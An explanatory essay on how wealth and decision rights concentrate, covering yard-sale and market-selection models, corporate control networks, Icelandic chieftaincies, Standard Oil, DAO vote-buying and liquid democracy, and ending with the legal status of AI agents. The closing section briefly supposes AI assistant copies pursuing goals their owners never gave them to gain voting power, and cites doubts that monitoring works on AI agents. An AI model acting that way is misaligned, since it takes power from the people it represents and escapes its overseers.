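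Börgers and Greengard (2023), in *A new probabilistic analysis of the yard-sale model*, give a short proof that one person eventually holds almost all the wealth in a group of any finite size. The proof uses the sum of the squares of each person's share of the total wealth. This sum is 0.2 for five equally rich owners and 1 if one of them owns everything. A bet with stake *s* raises it by 2*s*² on average. If Ada and Ben each have 20% of the wealth and stake 4%, one ends up with 24% and the other with 16%, and the sum rises by 0.0032. Since the sum cannot exceed 1, the stakes must eventually shrink towards zero. But everyone keeps being paired at random with everyone else, so the stakes can stay small only if at most one person still has substantial wealth.

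With probability 1, one person ends up with everything in the limit. Each person's chance of winning equals the share he started with, because his average wealth never changes. Five equal owners each have a 20% chance, and an owner who starts with 40% of the money has a 40% chance. Börgers and Greengard note that someone who always stakes a smaller fraction of his wealth is neither more nor less likely to end up with everything.

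### What stops the drift

Any tax on wealth prevents complete concentration if the proceeds are shared equally. Suppose that after each bet all five owners pay 1% of their wealth into a pool and divide it equally. Each then holds at least 0.2% of the total. The group may still be very unequal, and more so if richer owners have better odds, for example because they can borrow more cheaply and get better advice.

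Boghosian's *Is Inequality Inevitable?*, in Scientific American, describes a model that combines redistribution with an advantage for the richer party. One parameter, χ, sets how far redistribution moves everyone towards the average after each trade, and another, ζ, sets how strongly the coin favours the richer party. If ζ is larger than χ, a vanishingly small part of the population ends up with a fraction 1 − χ/ζ of all wealth. With a third parameter that allows for debt, the model matches three decades of American wealth data to within a sixth of a percent. The best fit for 2016 has χ = 0.036 and ζ = 0.050, which would put about 28% of the wealth in the hands of a tiny group if debt were ignored.

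A close fit doesn't show that mispriced trades caused the inequality, because other processes could produce a curve of the same shape. The economist Gabriel Zucman, who advised Senator Elizabeth Warren on a proposed wealth tax, told the online magazine The Pudding (2022) that the yard-sale model seemed "relevant as a simple statistical model of wealth distributions".

The basic model also leaves out gains from trade. Boghosian shows that wealth can still concentrate when the poorer party gains slightly on average. In his version she wins 20% of her wealth or loses 17%. One win and one loss leave her with 99.6% of what she had, and one person in a simulated population of 1,000 ends up with practically everything. But if her loss were even slightly smaller, below about 16.7%, her wealth would typically grow. How far the model applies to real trade therefore depends on how much wealth poorer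 people usually gain from a deal compared with what they risk in it.

### Better forecasts

Economists call the movement of wealth towards people who predict well *market selection*. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) illustrates it with traders who bet on which of two events will happen next.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. Ada believes this, while Ben believes that heads and tails are equally likely. Each starts with 100. In every round, they spend all their money on heads and tails tickets, which pay 1 if the coin lands on the named side. Each divides the money according to their own beliefs, so Ada spends 60% on heads and 40% on tails, while Ben spends half on each. This plan is best for someone who values every doubling of their wealth equally, however rich they are. The price of a ticket is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth, so in the first round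 a heads ticket costs 0.55 and a tails ticket costs 0.45.

Ada spends 60 on heads and 40 on tails. If the coin lands heads, she has 60/0.55, or about 109, and Ben has 91. If it lands tails, she has 89 and he has 111. Each expects to have 101 on average, going by their own beliefs, so both are glad to bet.

Heads multiplies the ratio of Ada's wealth to Ben's by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and tails multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. These are the same numbers as in Carl's bets, but now the good result comes up 60% of the time, which is above the break-even rate of 55%. If 60 of the first 100 tosses land heads, the ratio is

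1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰ ≈ 7.5,

and Ada holds 7.5/8.5, or about 88%, of the money. After 200 typical tosses she holds 98%. Luck still matters in the short run, since Ben is ahead after 100 tosses about 18% of the time.

The shares change exactly as a statistician's probabilities for the two beliefs would if she started with one half for each and updated by Bayes' rule. Starting wealth affects only how long the process takes. If Ada started with 1% of the money, she would typically need about 230 tosses to catch up. In the yard-sale model, starting with 1% would give her a 99% chance of losing everything.

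Patience also counts. Blume and Easley give each trader a survival index:

log(discount factor) − Σ *p* × log(*p*/*q*).

The discount factor measures how much a trader values a gain next round compared with the same gain now. The sum is over the possible events, where *p* is an event's true probability and *q* is the probability the trader gives it. The sum is zero for Ada and about 0.020 for Ben. In the long run, anyone whose index is below the highest loses everything. But if Ada's discount factor is 0.95 and Ben's is 0.98, her index is −0.051 and his is −0.040. Ben then ends up with all the money, because his greater willingness to save outweighs his error about the probabilities.

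Sometimes nobody wins permanently. If the coin were fair, and Ada thought the chance of heads was 60% while Ben thought it was 40%, they would be equally wrong. If they were also equally patient, each would repeatedly hold nearly all the money but always lose it later.

These results assume *complete markets*, in which people can trade a claim on every possible event at every date. Under this assumption, Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, show that only discount factors and beliefs determine who survives in any efficient allocation. Among people who learn from experience and whose initial ideas include the truth, those with fewer possibilities to rule out have the advantage. But nobody can insure against everything in real markets, so the conclusion may fail there. In one of their examples, an overly optimistic trader comes to dominate by saving too much.

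Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009), in *Market Selection*, find that accurate traders win out if the economy's resources stay within fixed limits. The same holds if people's relative risk aversion, a measure of how much they dislike risking a given fraction of their wealth, has a limit. They find that the result does not extend much beyond these two cases. Sandroni proved in 2000 that correct beliefs eventually dominate if people are equally patient and at least one of them is right. The economist Norman points out that Sandroni, like Blume and Easley, treats the economy's path as given, although trading may change it. For example, a rich investor's optimism about a town may get a factory built there.

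### Patience and the ownership of capital

Wealth can concentrate even when no one bets. Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, studies households that differ only in how patient they are. In the long run, the most patient household owns all the capital.

Suppose Ada values consumption next year at 96% of the same consumption now, and Ben values it at 94%. Ada keeps saving as long as capital earns more than 1/0.96 − 1, or about 4.2% a year. As capital builds up, its return falls to 4.2%, where she stops adding to her savings. Ben would need about 6.4% to leave his savings untouched, so at 4.2% he spends some of them each year until they are gone. Ben chose every step and still has his wage, but Ada ends up owning all the capital.

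The result holds only if patience never changes. If people became less patient as they grew richer, several households could keep some capital. Heirs may also differ from founders. According to *Dynastic Accumulation of Wealth* (Degan and Thibault, 2012), whether a family keeps a fortune or squanders it within a few generations depends on its appetite for accumulation and its willingness to make an effort. A fortune that depends on patience may therefore not last long after its patient owner dies. *Investment in time preference and long-run distribution* (Hayashi, 2019) reaches a less reassuring conclusion in a model where households can spend resources on becoming more patient. Those that start with enough patience and capital invest in more of both, and the balanced outcome between households is unstable.

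### One machine serving two people

The arithmetic of the coin bets also applies to people who never trade but share a decision-maker. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) considers two people who build or buy a machine to act for both. If they hold the same beliefs, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that an efficient machine gives each person's preferences a fixed Pareto weight. Critch and Russell show that this is no longer true if the two people's beliefs differ.

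In one of their examples, with the people renamed Ada and Ben, a robot will divide a cake between them. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30, and neither cares about its colour. Ada is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Ben is 90% sure that it will be green. Always splitting the cake gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives Ada the whole cake when it is red and Ben the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27. No fixed weights can give both of them 27, because the robot has to favour Ada when the cake is red and Ben when it is green.

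In general, an efficient machine chooses the action that maximises

*w*_A × *P*_A × *E*_A + *w*_B × *P*_B × *E*_B.

Here *w* is a person's starting weight, *P* is the probability the person originally assigned to everything the machine has since observed, given the machine's actions, and *E* is how much the person would expect to gain from the action. Each new observation therefore moves weight towards whoever thought it more likely. If the weights start equal and the machine observes 100 typical tosses of the 60% coin, Ada's weight rises to 88%, as her wealth did. Blume and Easley's condition for an efficient division of goods contains the same product of starting weight and probability.

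In the boiler contract, the weights changed because of private information, but Ada and Ben have none. Critch and Russell assume that each knows what the other believes and still sees no reason to change their mind. The deal looks good to both only because they disagree. If the cake were in fact equally likely to be red or green, the bet would be worth 15 to each on average, less than the 20 from an even split.

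Ben can limit his losses by being less certain. Suppose he gives a probability of 10% to Ada's view of the coin and 90% to his own. He then gives any run of tosses at least a tenth of the probability that she does. If they start with equal weights, her weight can never exceed ten times his, so he always keeps at least 1/11 of the total. A person can lose everything this way only by giving zero probability to the belief that proves right.

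Critch and Russell want to make shared AI systems attractive enough that, for instance, two nations would rather own one together than race to build their own. They note that such a contract works only if both sides still uphold it after the implicit bets have been settled. Their analysis also doesn't cover principals who keep some active control over the machine after building it. If Ben could withdraw, the machine would have to keep his weight above some minimum, as the boiler contract did once both partners could leave.

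### From wealth to control

Wealth can buy decision rights only where the rights are for sale. If Ada had all the money in the house but the votes stayed with the flats, she would still need two neighbours willing to sell. In a company, votes usually come with the shares, and whoever holds more than half of the shares can decide everything. One person can therefore gain full control long before owning all the wealth. If Ada and Ben had held all their money as shares in one company, the first coin toss would have given one of them about 55% of the company.

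Owning a business through a chain of companies lets someone control it with less money. Suppose Ada wants to control a factory worth 100 million. Buying 51% of it directly costs 51 million. She could instead hold 51% of a company whose only asset is 51% of a second company, whose only asset is 51% of the factory. Her stake would be worth 0.51³ × 100 million, or about 13 million, and she would still outvote the other shareholders at every level. Those shareholders bought their shares freely and receive their part of the profits.

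Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011), in *The network of global corporate control*, measured control of this kind across the world. They started with 43,060 transnational corporations in a 2007 database and followed every chain of ownership leading to or from them. The resulting network contained 600,508 companies and shareholders. Their main rule gave a majority shareholder full control of a company and the other shareholders none. They then added up the revenue each party controlled, directly or through other firms.

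The 737 largest holders, 0.61% of all holders, had 80% of the control over the corporations' value, whereas the top 4.35% accounted for 80% of operating revenue. At the centre was a core of 1,318 companies that collectively owned about three quarters of one another's shares. A group of 147 corporations within the core held nearly 40% of all control and almost fully controlled itself. Three quarters of the core were financial firms.

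The concentration was similar under two other rules that leave minority shareholders some control. But 147 firms are not one decision-maker, and Vitali and colleagues say no study has shown whether they ever acted as a bloc. Economists also disagree about whether financial firms use the votes attached to their shares. The figures therefore show only that the largest holders were in a position to exert control.

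### A network that centralises by itself

The 2007 data are a snapshot, so they can't show how the core arose. Managers might have planned it, or colluded. Krause, Peixoto and Bornholdt (2013), in *Spontaneous centralization of control in a network of company ownerships*, built a simulation to find out whether it could arise without either. Company *j*'s control is

*v*_j = 1 − α + α × Σ *w*_ij × *v*_i,

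where *w*_ij is the share of company *i* that *j* owns, and α sets how much control passes up to owners. With α at 0.5, a company that owns nothing has a control of 0.5, and one that fully owns two such companies has 1. The owners of a company divide its shares in proportion to their own control, on the assumption that more influential firms can afford to buy more.

The program repeatedly removes one ownership tie at random and adds another. It tends to keep the change if the new tie gives its owner more control than the old tie gave the seller. When the program keeps every change, the network stays random and no firm becomes very powerful. When it applies the comparison strictly to 30,000 companies, a tightly connected core of about 45 companies (0.15%) forms. The core controls about 57% of the network, although it directly owns shares in only a third of the companies. The most powerful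 1% control about 82%, and this figure hardly changes in a network ten times larger.

That is close to the real data, where 0.61% hold 80% of the control. Other features match less well. The simulated core is clearly separate from everyone else, while in the real network the number of holdings per firm varies smoothly over a very wide range. Krause and colleagues suggest this is because their simulation runs until it settles, while the real economy never does. They also treat all companies as identical and call the comparison qualitative. The simulation shows that a core can form without a plan, but not that the real one did. Its result also depends on an assumed link from control to buying power.

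If concentration does arise through this mechanism, laws against collusion would do little to prevent it. Krause and colleagues think limits on indirect control, exercised through shareholders that represent other companies, would be more promising.

### New people and new firms

All these models keep the same participants forever. Real economies gain new firms and new workers who save from their wages. Suppose Ada starts with all the wealth, spends her returns, and wins nothing from newcomers, who each year add savings equal to 2% of total wealth. After about 35 years she owns only half. A yard-sale economy could still concentrate wealth if newcomers lost it to her faster than they saved it.

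New wealth dilutes Ada's control more slowly than it dilutes her share of the economy. The newcomers' savings reduce that share, but her 51% of a company stays the same unless the company issues new voting shares or she sells some of hers. The newcomers can escape her control only by starting their own firms and refusing her offers to buy them.

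## Recorded cases: Icelandic chieftaincies, the oil trust and online voting tokens

The philosopher Robert Nozick predicted in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that if people buy protection from competing firms, one firm will come to dominate each territory. These firms, which he called protective agencies, defend their clients, judge complaints and enforce the judgements. Clients hire them voluntarily and delegate to them the right to decide when to use force on their behalf.

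Nozick's argument starts with a quarrel between clients of two protection agencies, where the agencies disagree about who is right. If the agencies fight and one usually wins, the loser's clients move to the winner. If each usually wins near its own base, people move house or change agency until each agency has its own territory. If the two are evenly matched, they agree to obey a common court to avoid expensive fights. In all three cases, everyone in an area ends up under a single system.

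Unlike most goods, protection varies in value with what the neighbours have bought, because a second-best protector loses to the best one. Each client who moves to the stronger agency leaves the weaker agency's remaining clients worse protected. Flat owners faced a similar problem when each owner who signed with the management company left those who had not signed worse off.

### Would the agencies collude?

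The economist David Friedman, who proposed private protection in *The Machinery of Freedom* a year before Nozick, expects agencies to avoid fighting. War is expensive, so any two agencies would do better to agree in advance on an arbitrator for disputes between their clients. He also sees no economies of scale large enough to favour a single giant agency. He wrote that two or three agencies covering the whole United States might conspire to become a government, but if there were 10,000, the clients of any conspirators could hire another agency.

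Tyler Cowen (1992), in *Law as a Public Good*, replied that the agencies' success at keeping the peace makes collusion likely. Agencies that can keep an agreement to arbitrate can also keep one to raise prices, and they can punish a newcomer by refusing to arbitrate with its clients. In his *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy*, Cowen complained that Friedman "wishes to have it both ways", with agencies that cooperate well enough to produce public goods but never well enough to form a coercive monopoly.

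The dispute is over whether agencies need a common organisation or, as Friedman argues, can deal with each other in pairs. Ten agencies can keep the peace with 45 agreements, one for each pair, and an eleventh agency needs ten more. An agency that refuses to sign with the newcomer has to fight the newcomer's clients at its own expense, while the benefit of keeping prices high goes to all ten, so each agency acting alone would probably sign. A boycott lasts only if the boycotting agencies also punish anyone who deals with the newcomer, as people in Akerlof's model of caste shun anyone who trades with an outcast.

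In *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"* (1993), Bryan Caplan credited Cowen with the first powerful reason to expect collusion, but went on to criticise it. In *Law as a Regulated Private Good* (2000), Robin Hanson agreed with Friedman that agencies with outlaw rules would lose customers even without much coordination against them. He also thought the agencies might need little collusion to do their ordinary business, but he still considered collusion a serious concern and proposed antitrust regulation for private law. That solution needs a regulator strong enough to overrule the agencies, which would make it much like a state.

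### Chieftaincies in medieval Iceland

Friedman's best-known historical example is Iceland from its settlement, which began about 870, to its submission to the king of Norway in 1262–64. The country had courts and a national assembly, the Althing, but no king, police or army. Whoever won a case had to enforce the verdict himself or find someone else to do it. A farmer too weak to enforce a verdict turned to a chieftain, or *goði*.

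In medieval Iceland, a chieftaincy gave its owner a vote in the legislative council and the right to appoint judges. Gogłoza (2018), in *Anarchist Visions of the Medieval Icelandic Non-State Socio-Political Order*, cites separate passages in one saga where a chieftaincy changes hands by purchase, gift and inheritance. A sale transferred the position permanently, whereas a farmer's allegiance to a chieftain was closer to a delegation. Every farmer had to follow some chieftain, but at a set time he could end the tie before witnesses and choose another in his quarter of the country. A buyer could therefore lose the followers who made the chieftaincy valuable.

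For a long time, the market in chieftaincies did not concentrate power. Byock (2022), in *Viking Age Iceland Privatization of Power in the Tenth Century*, argues that it helped to keep the country stable. Birth was no formal barrier, so an ambitious farmer could become a chieftain himself and had less reason to overturn the system. Besides paying the purchase price, he needed the ability to attract and lead supporters.

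| Date | Who held power |
|---|---|
| 930 | 36 chieftains |
| Mid-11th century | Perhaps 50–60 chieftaincies |
| 1118 | About 30 chieftaincies |
| Early 13th century | Nine or ten chieftains |
| Mid-13th century | Five families |
| 1262–64 | The king of Norway |

The first four figures come from the historian Jón Viðar Sigurðsson. Palsson (2001), reviewing his book, calls the account lucid and well argued but partly conjectural. The figure of five families comes from Durrenberger's *Chiefly Consumption in Commonwealth Iceland* (1988). The units differ from row to row, so the table shows the direction of change better than its speed. On Sigurðsson's figures, the number of power holders rose for about a century and then fell by more than four fifths over the next 170 years.

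Purchase plays little part in the account of the final stage in *From Charismatic Power to State Power* (Jakobsson, 2016). By 1190 Guðmundr Þorvaldsson had acquired control of two chieftaincies in the north. He abolished the region's spring assembly, on the pretext of avoiding conflict there, and from then on a single lord ruled the region.

Three brothers from the Sturlung family gained power in the west and north by other routes:

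- Þórðr got a chieftaincy through his mother's personal and political relationship with another chieftain.
- Sighvatr married into the leading northern family, and later took over Guðmundr's old region when its lord retired to a monastery.
- Snorri seized power from his mother's relatives in one district. He later married the wealthiest woman in Iceland and married his daughters to other chieftains.

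The church helped them without intending to. In 1190 the Norwegian archbishop forbade priests to hold chieftaincies, and members of two rival families in the west chose careers in the church.

Many of the new regional lords controlled chieftaincies on behalf of other chieftains, who remained the legitimate owners. Jakobsson suggests that this may be one reason the arrangement was unstable, since it had neither tradition nor legal recognition behind it. In theory the owners had only delegated their power, but it was hard to take back from an armed regional lord.

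From 1235 the lords fought a series of wars that killed many of them. Sighvatr and his son Sturla died in battle in 1238, and a rival's men killed Snorri in 1241. Durrenberger traces the violence to changes in farming. Slaves had produced little more than they consumed, so large estates had not been profitable. Around the year 1000, people without enough land began to work for wages. They cost landowners less than slaves did because landowners did not have to support them all year. Large landowners could now profit from more land, but all of it already had owners, and no state protected their property. A chieftain had to be stronger than his neighbours to keep what he had, and he could become stronger only by taking from them.

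This resembles Nozick's point about relative strength. Nozick expected customers to switch to the stronger agency, but in Iceland the stronger lords also took land by force, which is not a voluntary contract under any definition.

Even before the wars, few people could choose their chieftain freely. Gogłoza reports about 4,560 farmers with full rights in the early 12th century, out of some 60,000 inhabitants. The members of a farmer's household belonged with the chieftain he followed. Historians disagree about how many farmers were tenants and how free they were. Orri Vésteinsson counts 2,500 leased farms in the 12th century and thinks their tenants were only technically free. Sigurðsson puts tenants at no more than a quarter of farmers even in the 13th century and considers them fairly independent. Durrenberger writes that a farmer who failed to support his chieftain risked losing his land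 and livestock. Such a farmer still followed his chieftain voluntarily by the weak definition used here, because he preferred it to standing alone.

By 1246 only two lords could still plausibly rule Iceland, Sighvatr's son Þórðr in the north and Gizurr Þorvaldsson in the south. Both were already retainers of King Hákon of Norway, and they sailed there to ask him to settle their dispute. This is close to Nozick's third case, in which evenly matched rivals accept an outside judge. But Hákon kept Gizurr in Norway and sent Þórðr home to bring the Icelanders under the crown. After further fighting, the regions accepted the king one after another between 1262 and 1264. According to Durrenberger, they asked for trading ships in return, because the chieftains depended on imported goods to keep their followers.

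Iceland ended up with one dominant power, as Nozick predicted, but only after more than three centuries and with the help of war and a foreign king. Friedman can fairly point to the long period in which private enforcement worked. The ending doesn't fit Cowen's mechanism well either. The last lords collected tributes from farmers, including a sheep-toll and a cheese-toll, as local monopolists might, but they could not hold a cartel together because their alliances kept collapsing into feuds.

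### The Standard Oil trust

The American oil refiners who formed the Standard Oil trust had courts to enforce their contracts, so they could pool control without an army. By about 1880, John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil Company of Ohio and its allies refined roughly 90% of the country's oil. They ran the business as partners but owned it through dozens of separate companies, and the laws then made it hard for a company to hold shares in companies in other states.

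In January 1882 about forty shareholders handed their shares in some forty companies to nine trustees, including Rockefeller. In exchange the shareholders received 700,000 trust certificates with a face value of $100 each, or $70 million in total. The certificates paid dividends and their owners could sell them, but the trustees voted the shares and chose the companies' directors.

Certificate holders kept some control because they elected the trustees. But the nine trustees owned about two thirds of the certificates, so the other holders could not replace them or end the trust without some of the trustees' votes. A holder could sell his certificates but could not exchange them for his old shares. Rockefeller owned a little over a quarter of the certificates, so on paper control belonged to the nine trustees as a group rather than to any one of them.

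The exchange was voluntary by almost any standard, because most of the signatories were already partners. Some of the earlier deals that brought companies into the group were less voluntary. In early 1872 Rockefeller bought 22 of his 26 competitors in Cleveland within about six weeks, paying in cash or Standard Oil shares. He was then a member of the South Improvement Company, a secret scheme under which railways would give members rebates and pay them part of what their rivals paid for freight. The scheme collapsed before it shipped any oil, but refiners had to decide whether to sell while it was still a threat. Some later said they had no real choice. Rockefeller maintained that he had paid fair prices, and sellers who took shares and kept them became rich.

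Courts needed two attempts to end the trust. Ohio's attorney general sued Standard Oil of Ohio in 1890 for handing control to outsiders. The state's supreme court ruled against the company in March 1892, and the trustees announced that they would dissolve the trust. They began to exchange trust certificates for shares in twenty companies, but the same men held the majority in each and went on running them together. By 1899 New Jersey law allowed one corporation to hold the shares of others, and the group put its companies under Standard Oil of New Jersey.

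In 1911 the United States Supreme Court broke that company into 34. By then competitors, some using newly discovered oil fields, had reduced Standard's share of refining to about 64%. Each shareholder received a proportional stake in every successor company, so the companies initially had the same owners. Central control had lasted 29 years from the signing of the trust agreement, including 19 years after the Ohio court ruled against it.

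### Votes attached to tokens

Many online organisations now sell voting rights openly. In a *decentralised autonomous organisation*, or DAO, a program on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) holds the money and counts the votes. Members vote with tokens that anyone can buy, and may decide how to spend the money or change the software.

*Designing a Token Economy* (2026) compares two exchanges for digital currencies that work this way. Uniswap gives one vote per token. Earlier research cited in the paper found that voting power on Uniswap had a Gini coefficient of 0.996, the value it would have if 0.4% of holders shared all the votes equally. The same research put the "Nakamoto-style threshold", the smallest number of holders who together control the outcome, at 11. The threshold is more useful here, because a large number of tiny accounts can push the Gini coefficient close to 1 however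 the largest holders divide the rest of the votes. The 11 holders are an oligarchy if they act together, but none of them can decide the outcome alone.

The other exchange, Curve, spreads votes more widely than Uniswap, though *Designing a Token Economy* still finds them meaningfully concentrated. Curve specialises in stablecoins, digital currencies whose issuers try to keep their price fixed, usually at one dollar. It gives newly issued CRV tokens to people who supply coins for trading. CRV holders get votes only if they lock their tokens, and they cannot sell them until the lock ends. Locking 100 CRV for four years, the maximum, gives 100 votes, while a one-year lock gives 25. The number of votes falls steadily as the end of the lock approaches.

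A second organisation, Convex, started in 2021 and gathered a large share of these votes in the following way:

1. A CRV holder hands her tokens to Convex, which locks them for the maximum term and keeps renewing the lock.
2. Convex gives her a new token for each CRV. The new token earns a share of Curve's trading fees and extra rewards, but she can never exchange it for CRV at Convex. If she wants her money back, she has to find a buyer for the new token.
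3. Curve pays higher rewards to suppliers of coins who also hold votes. Convex uses its votes to earn these higher rewards for suppliers who have none, and keeps part of the proceeds.
4. Convex passes some of that money to the people who gave it their CRV, which attracts more CRV and therefore more votes.
5. Owners of Convex's own token, CVX, decide how Convex votes in Curve. They must lock their CVX for at least 16 weeks to take part, according to *Concentration in Governance Control Across Decentralised Finance Protocols* (2025).

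By 2022 Convex held roughly half of all the votes in Curve. Like the oil shareholders, the CRV holders had exchanged their votes for a tradable claim on income. Their deal is even harder to undo, because a majority of them cannot end the lock. It was also attractive to small holders, since someone with a few hundred CRV had almost no influence over Curve and gave up little by selling their votes.

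Half of the votes may give less control than it seems, because Curve's most frequent vote has no single winner. *Emergent Outcomes of the veToken Model* (2023) explains that voters decide every week how Curve divides new CRV among its trading pools. Someone with 3% of the votes can direct about 3% of the new tokens to the pool she prefers. Even a small share of the votes is therefore worth buying, whereas a buyer in the markets for yes-or-no votes that Casella and colleagues studied wanted either a majority or nothing.

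This has created a rental market with many buyers. On a site called Votium, anyone can pay CVX holders to vote for a particular pool. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Curve issues $1 million worth of CRV in a week. The issuer of a new stablecoin wants people to supply it for trading, and 3% of the votes would send those suppliers $30,000 of the CRV. If the issuer can rent those votes for $20,000, it saves a third of what it would pay to reward the suppliers directly. The CVX holders can rent their votes to someone else in the next round. One issuer, Frax, locks CRV itself, holds a stake through Convex and also pays for votes on Votium.

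The same Curve votes also decide software upgrades and the use of the treasury, where a majority does win everything. If Convex held 51% of the votes and cast them all one way, people with 51% of the locked CVX could settle such a question. As in a chain of companies, their share would correspond to only 0.51 × 0.51, or about 26%, of the votes in Curve. This extra power depends on Convex casting its votes as a block, and would disappear if Convex divided them in the same proportions as its members' votes.

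Convex competes with Yearn and Stake DAO, which also lock CRV for their users. Aura Finance has a similar relationship with another exchange, Balancer. Because Convex never unlocks its tokens, its share can fall only if others lock new CRV faster than it does. If Convex had 50 of 100 votes and others locked enough CRV for 25 more, its share would drop to 40%.

*Designing a Token Economy* warns that figures based on token holdings miss turnout, delegation and influence outside the blockchain. These figures also depend on whether Convex is counted as one holder or as the thousands of people behind it. Gafni, whose theory of self-maintaining rules uses DAOs as its motivating case, notes that they rarely have a separate, stricter rule for amendments, so members can often rewrite a DAO's rules as easily as they pass any other motion.

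### Delegations that voters could take back

Members of Germany's Pirate Party also gathered votes online, but they didn't buy them, and every supporter could withdraw their vote at any time. The party used a program called LiquidFeedback to find out what its members wanted. A member could vote on each proposal herself or delegate her vote to someone else, for a single issue, a policy area or everything. The delegate could pass the vote on to a third person. All votes were public, though members could use pseudonyms.

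*Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) analysed the complete records from August 2010 to November 2013, covering 13,836 users, 6,517 proposals and 14,964 delegations. Most people received no delegations, while 38 received more than 100 each. The distribution became more unequal over time. Members also became less likely to delegate to each other and more likely to delegate to a few prominent people who did not delegate back. The right to withdraw a delegation did not prevent this concentration, although no one came close to being able to decide everything alone.

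Delegates and their supporters had often disagreed. Before a delegation, the two had voted the same way on 61% of the proposals both had voted on, compared with 51% for a random pair of users. Yet 84.9% of results would have been the same if nobody had delegated, even though delegates were free to use their judgement and could have changed the results a great deal.

To see how strong delegates used their power, Kling and colleagues distinguished between being able to decide a vote and changing its result. Suppose a proposal needs two thirds of the votes and has 140 out of 200, or 70%, without counting a delegate who holds 50 votes. She could block it by voting no, since 140 out of 250 is only 56%. If she votes yes, it passes as it would have without her, so she could have decided the vote but did not change its result. On average, strong delegates reversed the result in only about a third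 of the votes they could decide, and they used their power relatively less often than ordinary delegates did.

Powerful delegates also tended to vote with the majority, and they voted yes more often once they had many delegations. Kling and colleagues suspect social pressure, because everyone could see when a powerful delegate blocked a proposal, and her supporters could withdraw their delegations the same day. These yes votes helped proposals keep passing. As members gained experience, the share of proposals they approved in their direct votes fell from about 80% to below 50%, and eventually hardly anything would have passed. With delegated votes included, approval settled at about 70%.

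The standard indices of voting power, including Banzhaf's, underestimated how often the strong delegates could decide a vote, because these indices treat yes and no votes as equally likely. Members actually voted yes about 71% of the time, close to the two-thirds a proposal typically needed to pass, so a block of votes was more often enough to tip the result.

The delegates' restraint is encouraging, but the evidence comes from one party, and from votes that mostly served to survey opinion. A delegate had less to gain from ignoring her supporters than a lord in Iceland or a trustee of an oil company. Kling and colleagues see no reason to assume that such restraint will last. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (2018) points out that even if strong delegates behave responsibly, there is still a case for distributing power more evenly. After a congress in 2011, some party members began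 to argue about whether a system with such powerful delegates was democratic, and many users stopped taking part.

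## What contracts, compute and authority AI agents hold today

Each of the Pirate Party's strong delegates was one person whose supporters could see how she voted. An AI agent that votes or signs contracts for thousands of customers may be thousands of copies of one program, all run by one company. Giving such an agent authority might increase the power of the customer it acts for, the company that runs the copies, or the agent itself.

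Suppose Ben, Carl and Dora each let an AI assistant cast their vote at house meetings. These are delegations, because all three can take their votes back. If the assistants follow instructions, the owners keep their influence without having to attend. But if the assistants are copies of the same model, the company that runs them could adjust all three at once. It would then control three of the five votes and be a dictator over the roof without buying anything. The agent itself would gain power only if the copies pursued a goal that neither the owners nor the company had given them.

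### Who is bound when an agent signs

In law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of another, called the principal. Deborah DeMott, who wrote the standard American restatement of this area of law, argues in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026) that an AI agent is not an agent in this sense, but an instrument that a developer creates and a user deploys. Mik mostly agrees in *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026). Legal agency is a relationship that two persons consent to. The agent owes the principal loyalty, stays under the principal's control and is liable for losses it causes, so it needs assets of its own. A program is not a legal person, however sophisticated, and only a legislature can make it one.

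Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every US state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if nobody reviews the terms. The contract binds the people or firms who use the programs, so when an AI agent signs a lease, the rights and debts belong to the person or firm using it.

Air Canada tried to avoid this rule in *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 case in British Columbia. Its chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and made the airline pay.

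DeMott thinks some parts of agency law may still be useful, such as *apparent authority*, which protects outsiders who reasonably believe that an agent is authorized to act for someone. If a shop's AI manager ordered 5,000 candles against its instructions, the supplier could argue that the owner had presented the AI as the manager. Mik doubts that the doctrine fits, because a customer who deals with a company's software may see only the company, not a separate agent. She adds that the doctrine may be unnecessary, since the user of a tool is liable for it anyway.

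The law assumes that a principal knows whatever her agent knows that is relevant to the agent's work. If AI systems were legal agents and Dora's assistant had processed an email showing that the builder was bankrupt, a court might treat Dora as having known. DeMott notes that applying this rule could simplify lawsuits. Mik is more cautious, because it is hard to tell what a neural network "knows".

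Saying that the rights belong to "the user" leaves open who steers the agent. *AI Agents are not ready* points out that the people who train a model, host it, build products on it and supply its tools all affect what it does. Agency law, however, always deals with pairs of one principal and one agent. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that agency law lacks adequate tools for such "shadow principals" and proposes to adapt it. In the house example, the contract for the roof would bind Ben, Carl and Dora even if the company had shaped their assistants' votes.

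Kolt (2026) adds that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways of keeping a human agent honest, may work less well or fail on a system that makes decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale. Desai and Riedl (2026) are more optimistic, arguing that ordinary software design can control an AI agent in ways arguably stronger than the law's control over a human one. In *client-server* software, one program sends requests that another can carry out or refuse. A bank's server can refuse any payment above 500, for instance, while the law can usually only punish an employee after he has overspent.

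### Statutes, and proposals to give AI systems rights

Legislators have mostly settled who is liable for harm involving AI agents but have left other questions about agents open. According to the international law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), a California statute now bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The firm also reports that in June 2026 the president ordered the Department of Justice to prioritise cases against people who use AI agents for harmful purposes. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes a bill by Senator Mark Warner that would create a federal framework for consumer agents. The trade publication Forkast writes that no country has yet passed a comprehensive law on AI agents.

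Idaho ruled out legal personhood for AI systems in 2022, and Utah did so in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would do the same and also forbid AI systems to own property or manage a company.

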